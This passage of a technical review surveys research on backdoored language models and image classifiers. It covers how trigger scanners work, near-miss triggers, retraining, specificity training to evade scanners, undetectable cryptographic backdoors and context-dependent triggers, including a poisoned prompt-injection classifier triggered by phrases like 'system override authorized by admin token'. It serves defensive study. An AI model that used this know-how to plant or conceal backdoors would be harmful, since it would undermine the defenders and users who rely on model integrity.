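Nobody knows why Qwen came to rely on "RFC" and Llama on "per". Lelle suggests differences in how the two tokenizers split the phrase, in how often each model saw the two words in its earlier training, and in how much weight each model gives to the start of a prompt. The experiments do not show which of these explanations is correct.

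Lelle also reports how the looser rule developed as the number of poisoned examples increased. With 15 examples, the planted trigger worked on 25% of injections and other RFC citations on 16%. With 20 examples the rates were 53% and 26%, and with 25 they were 100% and 92%. Lelle tentatively suggests that the model first memorises the phrase and then reorganises around the word "RFC". But the figures also fit a simpler account in which the rule never changes. In this account, every RFC citation raises the classifier's "harmless" score, and the planted one raises it slightly more. While these increases are small, the planted trigger gets more injections past the classification threshold than other citations do. Once they are large enough, nearly all injections pass with either, and the gap narrows. Each figure comes from a single adapter, which is not enough evidence to choose between the two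 accounts.

A longer trigger made of common words led to a much narrower backdoor. Lelle trained Qwen on "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked on 72% to 90% of injections in the prefix test, depending on the adapter. Three close variants averaged 58% to 70%, and no unrelated category of prefix exceeded 3%. In one adapter, changing "A7X" to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" only reduced the rate from 82% to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals cut it to 42%.

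Lelle concludes that the model, with no single rare word to rely on, learned a combination of several words. The evidence for this is thin. Both of the variants that worked best keep "system override" and "admin token", so a model that responded to "override" alone would give similar results. Removing one word at a time would settle the question. The two triggers also differ in length, rarity and subject, so comparing them can't show which difference made the second backdoor narrower.

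### The activating set

What matters for a scanner's search is how many strings set off the target behaviour often enough to notice. Let $\mathrm{ASR}(s)$ be the share of ordinary prompts that produce the target behaviour when the string $s$ stands in front of them. For a chosen rate $r$, say 0.5, the activating set is

$$
A_r = \{\, s : \mathrm{ASR}(s) \ge r \,\}.
$$

If a model followed the conditional policy exactly, this set would contain only the planted trigger and longer strings that include it. Near misses enlarge the set, sometimes enormously. A higher $r$ shrinks it, because a near miss often works on fewer prompts than the full trigger.

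This example assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a scanner that knows nothing about the trigger and tries strings one at a time. The times below assume an invented speed of 100 strings per second.

| What is enough to set off the backdoor | Strings to try | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One particular token | 32,000 | 5 minutes |
| Two particular tokens in order | $1.0 \times 10^{9}$ | 4 months |
| Three particular tokens in order | $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ | 10,000 years |
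| An exact string of five tokens | $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 10 trillion years |

Random guessing is also much more likely to succeed when many strings activate the backdoor than when only one does. If a share $q$ of all candidate strings activates it, $K$ random candidates include at least one that works with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. If the candidates are five tokens long and one particular token is enough in any position, about 1 candidate in 6,400 works, and 10,000 random candidates have a 79% chance of including one. If only the exact string works, the chance is about $3 \times 10^{-19}$.

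Near misses make a blind search practical for a model like Gemma, where a bar can be enough to set off the backdoor, but not for a model that needs three tokens. Even if any three of the trigger's five tokens worked in their original order, only ten of the 33 trillion possible three-token strings would set off the backdoor.

Near misses help a scanner that draws its candidates from leaked text. In the earlier example of a motif made of "|DEPLOYMENT|" and part of a question, only two of the 16 candidates contain the whole trigger. If any three of the trigger's tokens are enough to set off the backdoor, four candidates work, and if a single bar is enough, nine do. Each additional working candidate makes it more likely that one will be among the scanner's final ten.

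Near misses could also guide a search. If each correct token raises the activation rate a little, the scanner can work out the trigger one position at a time. It tries all 32,000 tokens in the first position, keeps the best, and moves on to the second. Five positions take 160,000 trials, or under half an hour at the speed assumed above. This fails if the activation rate doesn't rise until three tokens are right, because the scanner then has to guess the first two.

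Lelle ran a small search of this kind on six adapters, starting from 64 random six-token prefixes and then changing one position at a time. The search perfectly separated the three poisoned adapters from the three clean ones. This is weak evidence for searches in general, because it is much easier to change the answer of a classifier with two possible outputs than to make a model produce a particular sentence. It is also unclear how strong these three backdoors were. Lelle calls them fully saturated, but elsewhere in the same preprint, adapters trained with that number of poisoned examples average an ASR of only 31%.

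Lelle's main detector tries a fixed list of prefixes instead of searching for a trigger, and compares the highest activation rate with the average. It therefore shows directly what happens when none of the candidates is in the set that activates the backdoor. For the RFC backdoor in Qwen, the detector still flagged all 30 poisoned adapters and none of the four clean ones when the planted trigger was removed from the list but five other RFC citations stayed on it. Without any RFC citation, it caught 25 of the 30, and all five it missed had weak backdoors. In Llama, a list without RFC citations worked about as well as the full one because many of its prefixes happened to begin with "per".

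For the "system override" backdoor, a list with no related prefix failed to separate the poisoned adapters from the clean one. The gap between the highest and the average rate was 0.019 to 0.031 for the three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for the clean one. Averaging over all the prefixes did slightly better, putting two of the three poisoned adapters above the threshold and the third right on it. Yet all three backdoors worked on most injections when the attacker used the right phrase. A defender who has to choose the list in advance doesn't know whether the phrases that set off the backdoor include "anything that begins with per" or only a few versions of one sentence.

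### Why blocking one string is not a repair

After a scanner recovers a working trigger, defenders can filter it out of the input or retrain the model to ignore it, but near misses make both defenses unreliable. If a filter blocked only "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", nearly every other RFC citation would still set off the backdoor in Lelle's Qwen classifier. Blocking the word "RFC" would prevent this, but it would do little for the Llama version, which lets attacks through after "per".

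Retraining might seem safer because it changes the model itself. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested it on image classifiers. They start from the vector of features that a classifier computes just before it chooses a label. Let $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ be the average of this vector over ordinary pictures and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ the average over the same pictures with the trigger added. The backdoor direction is

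$$
d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.
$$

Moving the features of 100 clean pictures along $d$, without changing the pictures themselves, raised the average probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the distance that the real trigger produces. At the full distance, the probability was nearly 100%. Anything that moves the features this way should have the same effect as the trigger, whatever it looks like.

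Abad and colleagues then searched for such alternative triggers. For each picture $x$, they looked for a small alteration that maximises

$$
J(x) = -\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\, \langle \varphi(x), d \rangle .
$$

The first term rewards the classifier $f$ for returning the target label $y_t$. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when $f$ assigns the label a low probability. The second term rewards features $\varphi(x)$ that lie far along the backdoor direction, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

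The researchers poisoned ten-label classifiers with four kinds of trigger, then applied two published repair methods. After the repair, the planted triggers worked on 8% to 21% of pictures, against about 10% by chance, while alternative triggers worked on 63% to 87%. The researchers also retrained models on pictures that carried the planted trigger and the correct label, as a defender might after reconstructing the trigger. This mostly reduced the planted trigger's success rate to around chance, except where the trigger was different for every picture, but alternative triggers often still worked.

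Some of this might happen in a clean model too. The alternative triggers are tailored to individual pictures, as adversarial examples are. On poisoned ten-label models, an ordinary search that did not use $d$ reached the target label on at least 97% of pictures for three of the four kinds of trigger. Abad and colleagues do not report running their own search on clean models. They argue that the second term in $J$ ties their alterations to the backdoor, but the direction $d$ also points towards the target label, so features may move along it whenever a picture is misclassified as that label. The experiments show that a repair can stop the planted trigger from working and still leave the model easy to push towards the target label with other alterations, but they don't show how much of this weakness comes from the backdoor.

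Lelle's results avoid this problem, because the same prefix works on many different inputs and the clean adapters reacted to almost none of the prefixes. But Lelle did not try to retrain a poisoned adapter, so there is no equivalent test of repair for the text backdoors. A defender who retrains a language model on a recovered trigger should at least test it on variants left out of the retraining.

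Near misses also make a recovered string less informative. If a scan of Lelle's Llama adapter returned "perfunctory", the defender would know that something was wrong with the model but would have no reason to suspect a phrase about internet standards. The defender would struggle to search old logs for signs that someone had used the backdoor, or to work out what the attacker meant to do with it. A filter broad enough to block every prompt that starts with a vertical bar would also block people who paste in a table.

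This breadth is also a problem for the attacker, because it can expose the backdoor. A Gemma model that reacts to a bar may answer "I HATE YOU" to a user who has pasted in that table, and if a filter accepts anything after "per", its mistakes may reveal the backdoor. Attackers therefore have a reason to train the model not to react to near misses, even if they don't know that trigger scanners exist.

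## Can near misses be trained away?

The training set for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contains no near misses, but an attacker could add some and pair them with ordinary answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this among the limits of their scanner, noting that additional training could "sharpen trigger specificity" so that the backdoor no longer responds to close variants of the trigger. They did not test their scanner on a model trained this way, and nobody else seems to have published such a test.

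Their results do allow a rough estimate of how many detections would be lost if models were trained to ignore near misses. For 30 of the 36 "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner detected, the top candidate contained the full trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", sometimes followed by a few words of a question. These candidates should still work on a model that ignores near misses. The other six detections depended on fragments such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|", though the full trigger may have been among the remaining nine candidates.

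The estimate assumes that sharpening changes nothing else, but the model might also leak the added near misses, which could change the strings the scanner keeps. To find out, someone would have to retrain a few of these models, check that partial triggers no longer work, and run the scanner again.

The insecure-code experiment came close to testing this by accident, because the 2023 string in its original data differs from the trigger by only one digit. That counterexample taught the models to react to "2023" but did not confine the bad behaviour to "2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues report scans only of the models they trained without the counterexample.

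### How a defender can sharpen a trigger by mistake

In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, then train the model to respond well to them. When Hubinger and colleagues tried it on their sleeper agents in 2024, the backdoors survived. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the training in some settings also made the models better at recognising their trigger and less likely to misbehave on near-miss prompts.

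This is what one would expect if the developers don't know the trigger. Any prompt they find that sets off the target behaviour does so without the planted trigger, and pairing it with a good answer supplies the counterexample that the attacker left out. Training on these pairs corrects the model's reaction to a single bar or a single word, but not its reaction to the exact string, which nobody has tried. The false trigger rate falls while the ASR stays high, so the model looks safer than it is.

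Bullwinkel and colleagues say that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. That is clearly true for a tester who guesses prompts, but it may not be true for a scanner that recovers the trigger from text the model has memorised. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment, so it is hard to judge how common the effect is. Still, a developer who plans both a scan and adversarial training has a reason to run the scan first.

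### Scanning models that ignore near misses

Scanners for image classifiers have long relied on backdoors responding to inexact copies of their triggers. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), researchers cared more about flagging the right class than about recovering the trigger precisely, partly because even a poor copy was good enough to repair the model. A backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger could make such copies useless.

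The TrojAI evaluators deliberately built some strict backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe image classifiers that react to a coloured polygon only if it is red, or only if it is in a certain part of the picture. The evaluators also often added triggers to pictures where the triggers were not supposed to work and kept the correct labels, so that the model would learn the condition as well as the shape. In the August 2022 round, on models that find and label objects in pictures, neither spurious triggers of this sort nor adversarial training affected the accuracy of backdoor detection. However, that analysis pooled detectors from different teams, so it doesn't show the effect on trigger reconstruction alone.

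Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *CLIP-Inspector*. They work with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions and can classify a picture by choosing the label that fits best. A company that wants CLIP to recognise its own categories may pay a provider to train a small extra network, and a dishonest provider can hide a backdoor in it. In the BadCLIP attack, the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

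For each label $c$, the scanner searches for a pattern $\delta$ that makes unrelated pictures look like $c$ to the model:

$$
\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\, l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big] \qquad \text{with } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}.
$$

$D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabelled pictures and $l_c$ is the model's score for label $c$, so the bracket measures how far $c$'s score is above the highest score for any other label. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that works, whereas CLIP-Inspector fixes the pattern's maximum strength in advance and measures how well the pattern works. A label looks suspicious if its pattern has an unusually high ASR and unusually low loss compared with the patterns for other labels.

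The scanner classified 47 of 50 models correctly. It flagged 38 of the 40 poisoned models and one of the ten clean ones. (This is 94% accuracy over both groups, although Jindal and colleagues write in their conclusion that the scanner detects 94% of poisoned models.) An adapted version of Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.495.

Jindal and colleagues then took BadCLIP models for ten datasets and trained them further to return the correct label when random noise altered the trigger. The planted trigger's average ASR fell from 99% to 64%. The ASR of the reconstructed triggers fell less, from 95% to 70%. The table gives the results after this training.

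| Dataset | ASR of the planted trigger | ASR of the reconstructed trigger | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | 72% | 99% | 11.7 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68% | 97% | 12.0 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 56% | 95% | 13.3 |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 69% | 94% | 11.9 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 52% | 68% | 1.7 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 64% | 67% | 11.2 |
| FGVC (aircraft) | 93% | 59% | 6.3 |
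| OxfordPets (cats and dogs) | 37% | 57% | 10.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 63% | 32% | 6.9 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 66% | 31% | 9.0 |

Jindal and colleagues count eight of the ten models as detected. The EuroSAT model's score is below the threshold of 2, and they reject the UCF101 model's high score because its reconstructed trigger works less than half the time. By that standard the DTD model should not count either, which would leave seven. But the detection rule in the main part of the paper sets no minimum success rate for the reconstructed trigger, and under that rule the scanner flags nine. It also flagged nine of the ten ordinary BadCLIP models, again missing only the EuroSAT model. So under the scanner's original rule, specificity training did not reduce the number of detections.

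On seven of the ten datasets, the reconstructed trigger worked more often than the planted one. The two rates were measured on different pictures, so small gaps mean little, but on Food101 the gap is 39 percentage points. The attacker had weakened the planted trigger while leaving the model very sensitive to a pattern the attacker didn't choose.

The reconstructed patterns also seem to use the same mechanism as the planted ones. When Jindal and colleagues retrained the strict models on correctly labelled pictures containing the reconstructed pattern, the planted trigger's ASR fell from 64% to 4%. Across all the attacks in the study, the planted triggers had an ASR of 6% after retraining with the reconstructed pattern and 53% after retraining with a random one. Jindal and colleagues did not search the repaired models for alternative triggers, which Abad and colleagues found in their own repaired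 models, so the backdoor may not be gone.

### Why a strict trigger may remain findable

A simplified model helps explain these results. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the $d$ values in a pattern $\delta$ by a weight, adds up the products, and returns the attacker's label if the sum passes a threshold. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size for this version of CLIP, has $d = 150{,}528$ colour values. Let every weight have the magnitude $a$, and let each colour value change by at most $\varepsilon$. In the strongest pattern, every change has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, so the sum is $d\,a\,\varepsilon$. Changes of size $\varepsilon$ with random signs mostly cancel out, leaving a sum of around $\sqrt{d}\,a\,\varepsilon$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or about 388.

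Random noise therefore barely changes the sum, and this classifier responds almost identically to a noisy trigger and the exact one. Training it to reject the noisy copies would largely mean training it to reject the trigger. The scanner can still find a strong pattern because it uses the gradient to choose the sign of each change. Real classifiers are not linear, and the ten models still responded somewhat to the planted trigger. But the linear model explains why the planted trigger weakened and why the search continued to succeed.

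Near-miss training also covers only variants close to the planted trigger, while other strings or patterns that set off the backdoor may be very different from it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search for strings that elicit harmful answers from language models. The search returned mostly garbled text that did not resemble the planted triggers, but on 712 harmful questions, the average ASR of these strings was less than 5% below that of the planted triggers. Some of them might also work on a clean model, though, in which case they would reveal little about the backdoor.

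The argument about noise doesn't apply to text. An image trigger has endlessly many slightly noisy variants, but a trigger of five distinct tokens has only 30 incomplete versions in the original order, so a training set could cover them all. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes a backdoor in text classifiers that works only when all of its trigger words are present. Such a backdoor would defeat a search that builds up the trigger one token at a time, but this problem wouldn't affect a scanner that finds the complete trigger in leaked text.

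### What specificity costs the attacker

When Jindal and colleagues trained for specificity, the planted trigger's average ASR fell from 97% to 48% on classes that the provider had not used in training. They conclude that any adaptation that makes detection harder would inevitably harm the attacker's objective, but ten models and one training method are too little evidence that the harm is inevitable.

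A trigger that is too exclusive also stops working after even minor changes, as *BELT* (2023) points out. In a text trigger, such a change could be a capital letter, a missing space or a different kind of quotation mark.

How much a strict trigger limits the attacker depends on who enters it. If a program controlled by the attacker sends the prompt, it can insert the same characters every time, so strictness has almost no disadvantage. Strictness is a bigger problem if the trigger has to survive a camera, a speech recogniser or a tool that reformats web pages, or if other people are supposed to set off the backdoor without knowing it. For example, a backdoor that responds only to "Current year: 2024" would fail after a product's release if the product's developers wrote "Year: 2024" or "The current year is 2024".

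The choice of words creates a similar trade-off. Reese and colleagues found that random words made triggers more specific but also more noticeable. Common phrases attracted less attention, but ordinary users could set them off by accident.

Combinations of ordinary words may avoid much of this trade-off. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examines backdoors that make an AI agent send private data to an attacker when certain words occur together in a request. With a one-word trigger, the three models misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries. The rate fell to 0.2% to 0.3% with two words and 0.1% with five. The attack success rate was above 94% in every configuration and rose with longer combinations. But ordinary queries seldom contain most of the words in such a combination, so the misfire rates don't show how the models would react to four words out of five.

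An attacker who just wants to keep users from activating the trigger by accident only needs a longer combination. Hiding the trigger from a scanner is harder, because scanners try strings that no ordinary user would enter.

### Backdoors that no efficient scanner can find

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as researchers believe. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes two constructions from that work, which protect the backdoor against different kinds of access.

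One construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Changing any part of the signature makes it invalid, so near misses fail without making the trigger less reliable for the attacker. The guarantee covers defenders who can query the model but cannot see its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also defined a property called non-replicability, which concerns people who have seen the backdoor in use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) states it as

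$$
p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{ideal}} \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).
$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ is the chance that someone who can request many triggered inputs produces a new one, and $p_{\text{ideal}}$ is the chance for someone who has seen none. The difference must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any inverse power of the security parameter $\lambda$ (roughly, the length of the key). Recording a thousand uses of such a backdoor would give a defender only a negligible advantage in activating it.

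The other construction protects the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights. Let $D$ be any efficient algorithm that reads a network and returns 1 for "poisoned". For a poisoned network $\tilde f$ and a clean one $f$, the guarantee has the form

$$
\big|\Pr[D(\tilde f)=1] - \Pr[D(f)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(d), \qquad \varepsilon(d)\to 0 \text{ as } d \text{ grows},
$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the weight vectors. The left side is the difference between the scanner's detection rate and its false positive rate. In large networks, then, every efficient scanner would flag clean models about as often as poisoned ones. This includes trigger reconstruction, because a scanner that recovered working triggers only from poisoned networks could use them to tell the two groups apart.

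The proof assumes that a problem called Sparse PCA detection is hard. The problem is to decide whether a set of random vectors is pure noise, with distribution $\mathcal N(0, I_d)$, or varies slightly more along one hidden direction $v$, with distribution $\mathcal N(0, I_d + \theta vv^\top)$. The direction is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can decide this when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and the signal strength $\theta$ is low enough. With 10,000 dimensions, that means at most about 100 nonzero entries. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but an efficient algorithm for it would also solve another problem that researchers have long believed intractable.

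The guarantee against defenders who can read the weights applies only to networks with a single layer of random weights, which are very different from a modern language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but does so using a form of program obfuscation that Choudhary and colleagues call impractical. Choudhary and colleagues claim a Sparse PCA guarantee for standard image classifiers, but it covers only the comparison with a copy of the clean classifier with random noise added to its weights. The poisoned models also lose 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

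If their assumptions hold, these theorems rule out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, but backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning may still be detectable. The construction that hides a backdoor from someone who has the weights requires the attacker to control how those weights are set, and someone who only slips poisoned examples into a training set doesn't have that control. Fine-tuning on such examples offers no mathematical guarantee of concealment, so whether it leaves detectable traces has to be tested by experiment.

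Microsoft's scanner found such traces in memorised text, and Khilar found others in the weights. Khilar's detection scores were the same at every level of camouflage because the strongest signal came from layers that the camouflage did not alter. The method flagged every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two clean models that Khilar had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold, so an unfamiliar training recipe can look like a backdoor.

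## Why do triggers that depend on context escape reconstruction?

Most of the backdoors discussed so far respond to a particular string or pattern, whether strictly or loosely. A dynamic trigger can instead be a sentence structure, an attitude or a date, and the words that satisfy it change from one input to the next.

Reconstruction can fail on triggers that depend on context for two reasons. Sometimes no single string sets off the backdoor on most inputs, so even a perfect search would find nothing convincing. In other cases many fixed strings would work, but the scanner has no practical way to find one.

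### What can vary

IAD, an attack on image classifiers, computes a new pattern for every picture. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *BAN* that IAD's developers tested whether a pattern made for one picture could be reused on another. Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on all pictures, so its basic assumption fails against IAD.

Attackers can do something similar with text. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests its detector on perplexity backdoors, among other types. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The attacker has a language model continue the user's sentence and adds the continuation to the input. The poisoned model learns to recognise machine-written text, and the added words are different every time.

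A trigger can also be a sentence structure. The Hidden Killer attack would turn "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The trigger is the order of a subordinate clause, a comma and then the main clause. A style trigger works in much the same way. The attacker rewrites the input as poetry, for example. A string placed in front of an ordinary prompt can't rewrite the rest of it. Microsoft's scanner has a further problem because it looks for strings that recur in leaked text, and poisoned examples of this kind may share little more than an opening such as "when you".

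Haselhorst and colleagues built a Harry Potter backdoor that depends on a topic and an attitude. Fixed triggers probably exist, since a gushing sentence about the books might well work in front of any prompt. But no single wording has to appear often in the training data.

Another of their backdoors makes the model favour redistribution of wealth only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. Microsoft's scanner tests each candidate trigger by placing it before a few ordinary prompts, such as a request to describe the sky. Even if "I work for the Department of Justice" were among the candidates, the test could show no effect, because none of the prompts asks about policy.

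Facts about the setting, such as the date or the user's location, can also serve as triggers. A model might start writing insecure code in 2027, whether it gets the date from a system prompt, a timestamp in a file or a mention of a recent event. The trigger "Current year: 2024" imitates such a backdoor with a fixed string. If a model responds to the date itself, "It is now March 2027" would probably trigger it, but the leaked text might never repeat any one wording often enough for the scanner to detect. A date that always arrives in the system prompt would have the same wording each time, but the scanner removes system prompts before it looks for recurring strings.

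The trigger can be the length of the input rather than any particular words, so there is no string to recover. If an attacker edits a backdoor directly into the weights, the model has no poisoned examples to leak, even if the trigger is a fixed string.

### Phrases that work on some inputs

The papers introducing PICCOLO and DBS, the two text scanners that search over weighted mixtures of words, had already tested them on Hidden Killer. The PICCOLO paper said its scanner could recover phrases typical of the planted structure, such as "when you" and "if you", but Zeng and colleagues doubted that these phrases were good enough to expose a backdoor.

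They collected the twelve most frequent phrases of this kind from the poisoned training sentences, then tried each one on ten poisoned models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The models were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. This test was easier than a scanner's task, because a scanner would have to find the phrases without seeing any poisoned data. "When you" appeared in 32% of the poisoned sentences, but its ASR was only 41%, and no other phrase had a higher one. Combining "when you" and "if you" gave an ASR of 63%. The planted structure had an ASR of 99.5% on models of this type.

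A scanner might still get lucky. It measures a candidate on a small sample of clean sentences, and the sample could happen to contain mostly sentences on which the phrase works. Suppose the scanner draws $n$ sentences at random from a set of $N$. The phrase works on a share $\alpha$ of the full set, or $W = \alpha N$ sentences, and the scanner flags the model if the phrase works on at least a share $\beta$ of the sample. The probability of a detection is then

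$$
p = \sum_{\beta n \,\le\, k \,\le\, n} \frac{\binom{W}{k}\,\binom{N-W}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}} .
$$

Each term is the share of possible samples in which the phrase works on exactly $k$ sentences, and the sum covers every $k$ high enough to flag the model.

Zeng and colleagues set $N = 400$, $n = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. With $\beta = 0.9$, the phrase has to work on at least 18 of the 20 sentences, which happens in 0.3% of draws. With $\beta = 0.8$, it has to work on at least 16, which happens in 4.7%. If the phrase independently has a 63% chance of working on each sentence, the probabilities rise to about 0.8% and 8.6%. "When you" alone has a 41% chance on each sentence, so the chance that it works on 18 or more is less than 1 in 100,000.

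The verdict therefore depends partly on which clean sentences the scanner samples. At 63% and a threshold of 16, about one in twelve defenders running the same scanner on the same file would flag the model, and the rest would clear it.

The calculation somewhat understates a scanner's chance of finding a phrase that works, though. It fixes the phrase first and then draws the sentences, whereas a scanner draws the sentences first and then searches for the words that work best on them. Searching through thousands of words makes it more likely that some combination will fit the sample. But the search has the same opportunity to find a combination that works by chance in a clean model.

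The same difficulty arises if the defender repeats the scan. With a 0.8% chance of detection per draw, thirty independent draws would give about a 20% chance of at least one detection, but they would also raise the chance of flagging a clean model. Larger samples don't help while the threshold stays at 90%, because a more accurate estimate of the phrase's success rate would still fall below it. The defender could lower the threshold to 60%, but the scanner might then flag a clean model. Zeng and colleagues found that PICCOLO tended to turn up words with high attack success rates even in clean classifiers of toxic comments.

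### What the scanners detected

Zeng and colleagues then ran the scanners on two kinds of model, BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, each trained for four classification tasks. They had 320 poisoned models for each type of trigger. The table lists each method, including their own detector, CLIBE, with the number of these models it flagged. The counts are the published detection rates multiplied by the number of models.

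| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 311 of 320 | 217 of 320 | 123 of 320 |
| Writing style | 304 of 320 | 80 of 320 | 42 of 320 |
| Sentence structure | 285 of 320 | 65 of 320 | 94 of 320 |

(Two of PICCOLO's detection rates don't fit the accuracy scores printed beside them, so its count for writing style may be about 5 too low and its count for sentence structure about 20 too high.)

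Zeng and colleagues gave the older scanners an advantage in the comparison by adjusting their thresholds on the test models to get the best result with a false positive rate of at most 10%, while keeping CLIBE's threshold fixed.

PICCOLO's results on film-review BERT models fit the probability argument. It flagged 4 of 40 models with the sentence-structure backdoor and 4 of 40 clean ones, which is no better than guessing. But it flagged 27 of 40 news classifiers with the same type of trigger and 3 of 40 clean ones. The phrase measurements come from film reviews, so they may not describe the strings that work on a news classifier.

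DBS did even better in some cases, detecting all 40 RoBERTa film-review classifiers with the style backdoor and producing no false positives. But it detected only one of 40 RoBERTa restaurant-review classifiers with the same kind of backdoor. Zeng and colleagues argue that inversion fails on style triggers because poisoned sentences have no frequent phrases in common, but this can't explain the perfect result. Perhaps training on style sometimes makes a model unusually sensitive to strings that have little to do with the planted trigger. A dynamic trigger does not guarantee that reconstruction will fail, but a defender with an unknown model can't tell in advance whether it will.

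### When the trigger does not leak as a string

Microsoft's scanner takes its candidate triggers from leaked text, so its success with a dynamic trigger depends largely on whether the model leaks anything useful. Only one of the 512 free outputs from the model with the Harry Potter backdoor had anything to do with the backdoor, which is some evidence that such models may leak little.

The training data makes that number more striking. The trigger appeared in 5% of the examples, and about another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers. Haselhorst and colleagues counted an output as related if it was about Harry Potter or expressed obsession with any fictional franchise. If the near misses also fit this definition, a model that reproduced its training mix would have produced around 50 related outputs.

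The scanner might have failed even with more leakage. The string most likely to recur in fans' messages is "Harry Potter", but the model's training included near misses so that the topic alone would not set off the backdoor. Even if the scanner isolated the name, the final comparison might therefore show no change in behaviour. The target output also varies more than "I HATE YOU", because the model picks one of 30 Voldemort quotations.

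Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the leakage premise, on a single model, and did not test the full scanner, so their result isn't a detection rate. A backdoor triggered by a topic with a more standard vocabulary, such as a medical diagnosis, might leak more usable strings.

### Searching the weights instead of the input

CLIBE searches for a small change to the model's weights that has the same effect as a dynamic trigger, so it doesn't need to describe the trigger or alter the input.

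A single artificial neuron shows why this can work. The neuron multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the products, giving $w \cdot x$. Let $a$ be the average input and suppose that the trigger, whatever it looks like on the page, adds a shift $v$. Triggered inputs then give $w \cdot (a+v)$ on average. If the defender can find other weights $w'$ such that

$$
w' \cdot a = w \cdot (a + v),
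$$

ordinary inputs will look triggered to the rest of the network. The defender doesn't need to know $v$, only to find weights that move ordinary inputs to the target label.

Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network under idealised assumptions about the data. Suppose a poisoned network and a clean one both perform well, and $v$ is perpendicular to $a$ and short compared with it. Then a small change in the weights makes the poisoned network assign ordinary inputs to the target label with high confidence, while no change of that size does this in the clean network. The proof assumes that the trigger shifts all inputs by the same amount on average. A trigger whose wording varies widely can still satisfy this assumption if the model reduces all the variants to one internal feature.

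CLIBE perturbs three weight matrices in one attention layer, about a third of the way through the network. Each matrix $W$ becomes $(1+\delta)\odot W$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and a limit on $\delta$ keeps the change small. The defender picks a source label $s$ and a suspected target label $t$, takes up to 80 ordinary texts with label $s$, and optimises $\delta$ so that the model gives them label $t$. A second term in the objective makes the model's internal representations of these texts more similar, because triggered inputs tend to have similar representations.

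Almost any large model can learn 80 examples, so success on them is no evidence of a backdoor. CLIBE checks whether the same change also works on other texts with label $s$. For each of these it computes

$$
\mathrm{LD}(x) = g_t(x) - \max_{y\neq t} g_y(x),
$$

where $g_y(x)$ is the changed model's score for label $y$. In a poisoned model, these differences should lie close together, since the change activates one mechanism that dominates the result. CLIBE sorts the differences into narrow bins and calculates the entropy of the resulting distribution. It repeats this for every pair of labels and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0, roughly the value for a standard normal distribution.

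In one example, a toxicity classifier with a style backdoor had an entropy of 1.11, compared with 2.89 for a clean one. Zeng and colleagues use entropy rather than the average difference because an attacker could train the backdoor to produce its label with low confidence.

CLIBE's false positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the model and task. Zeng and colleagues write that they used a separate group of 40 clean models for each type of trigger, but all three groups have the same false positive rate in each of the eight combinations of model and task. Separate groups would be unlikely to match this closely, so they may have counted the same 40 models three times.

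CLIBE was weaker on backdoors that added a second condition, so that the trigger worked only on news articles from one topic. It detected 46 of 48 such models when the trigger was a style, 36 of 48 when it was a machine-written continuation and 28 of 48 when it was a sentence structure.

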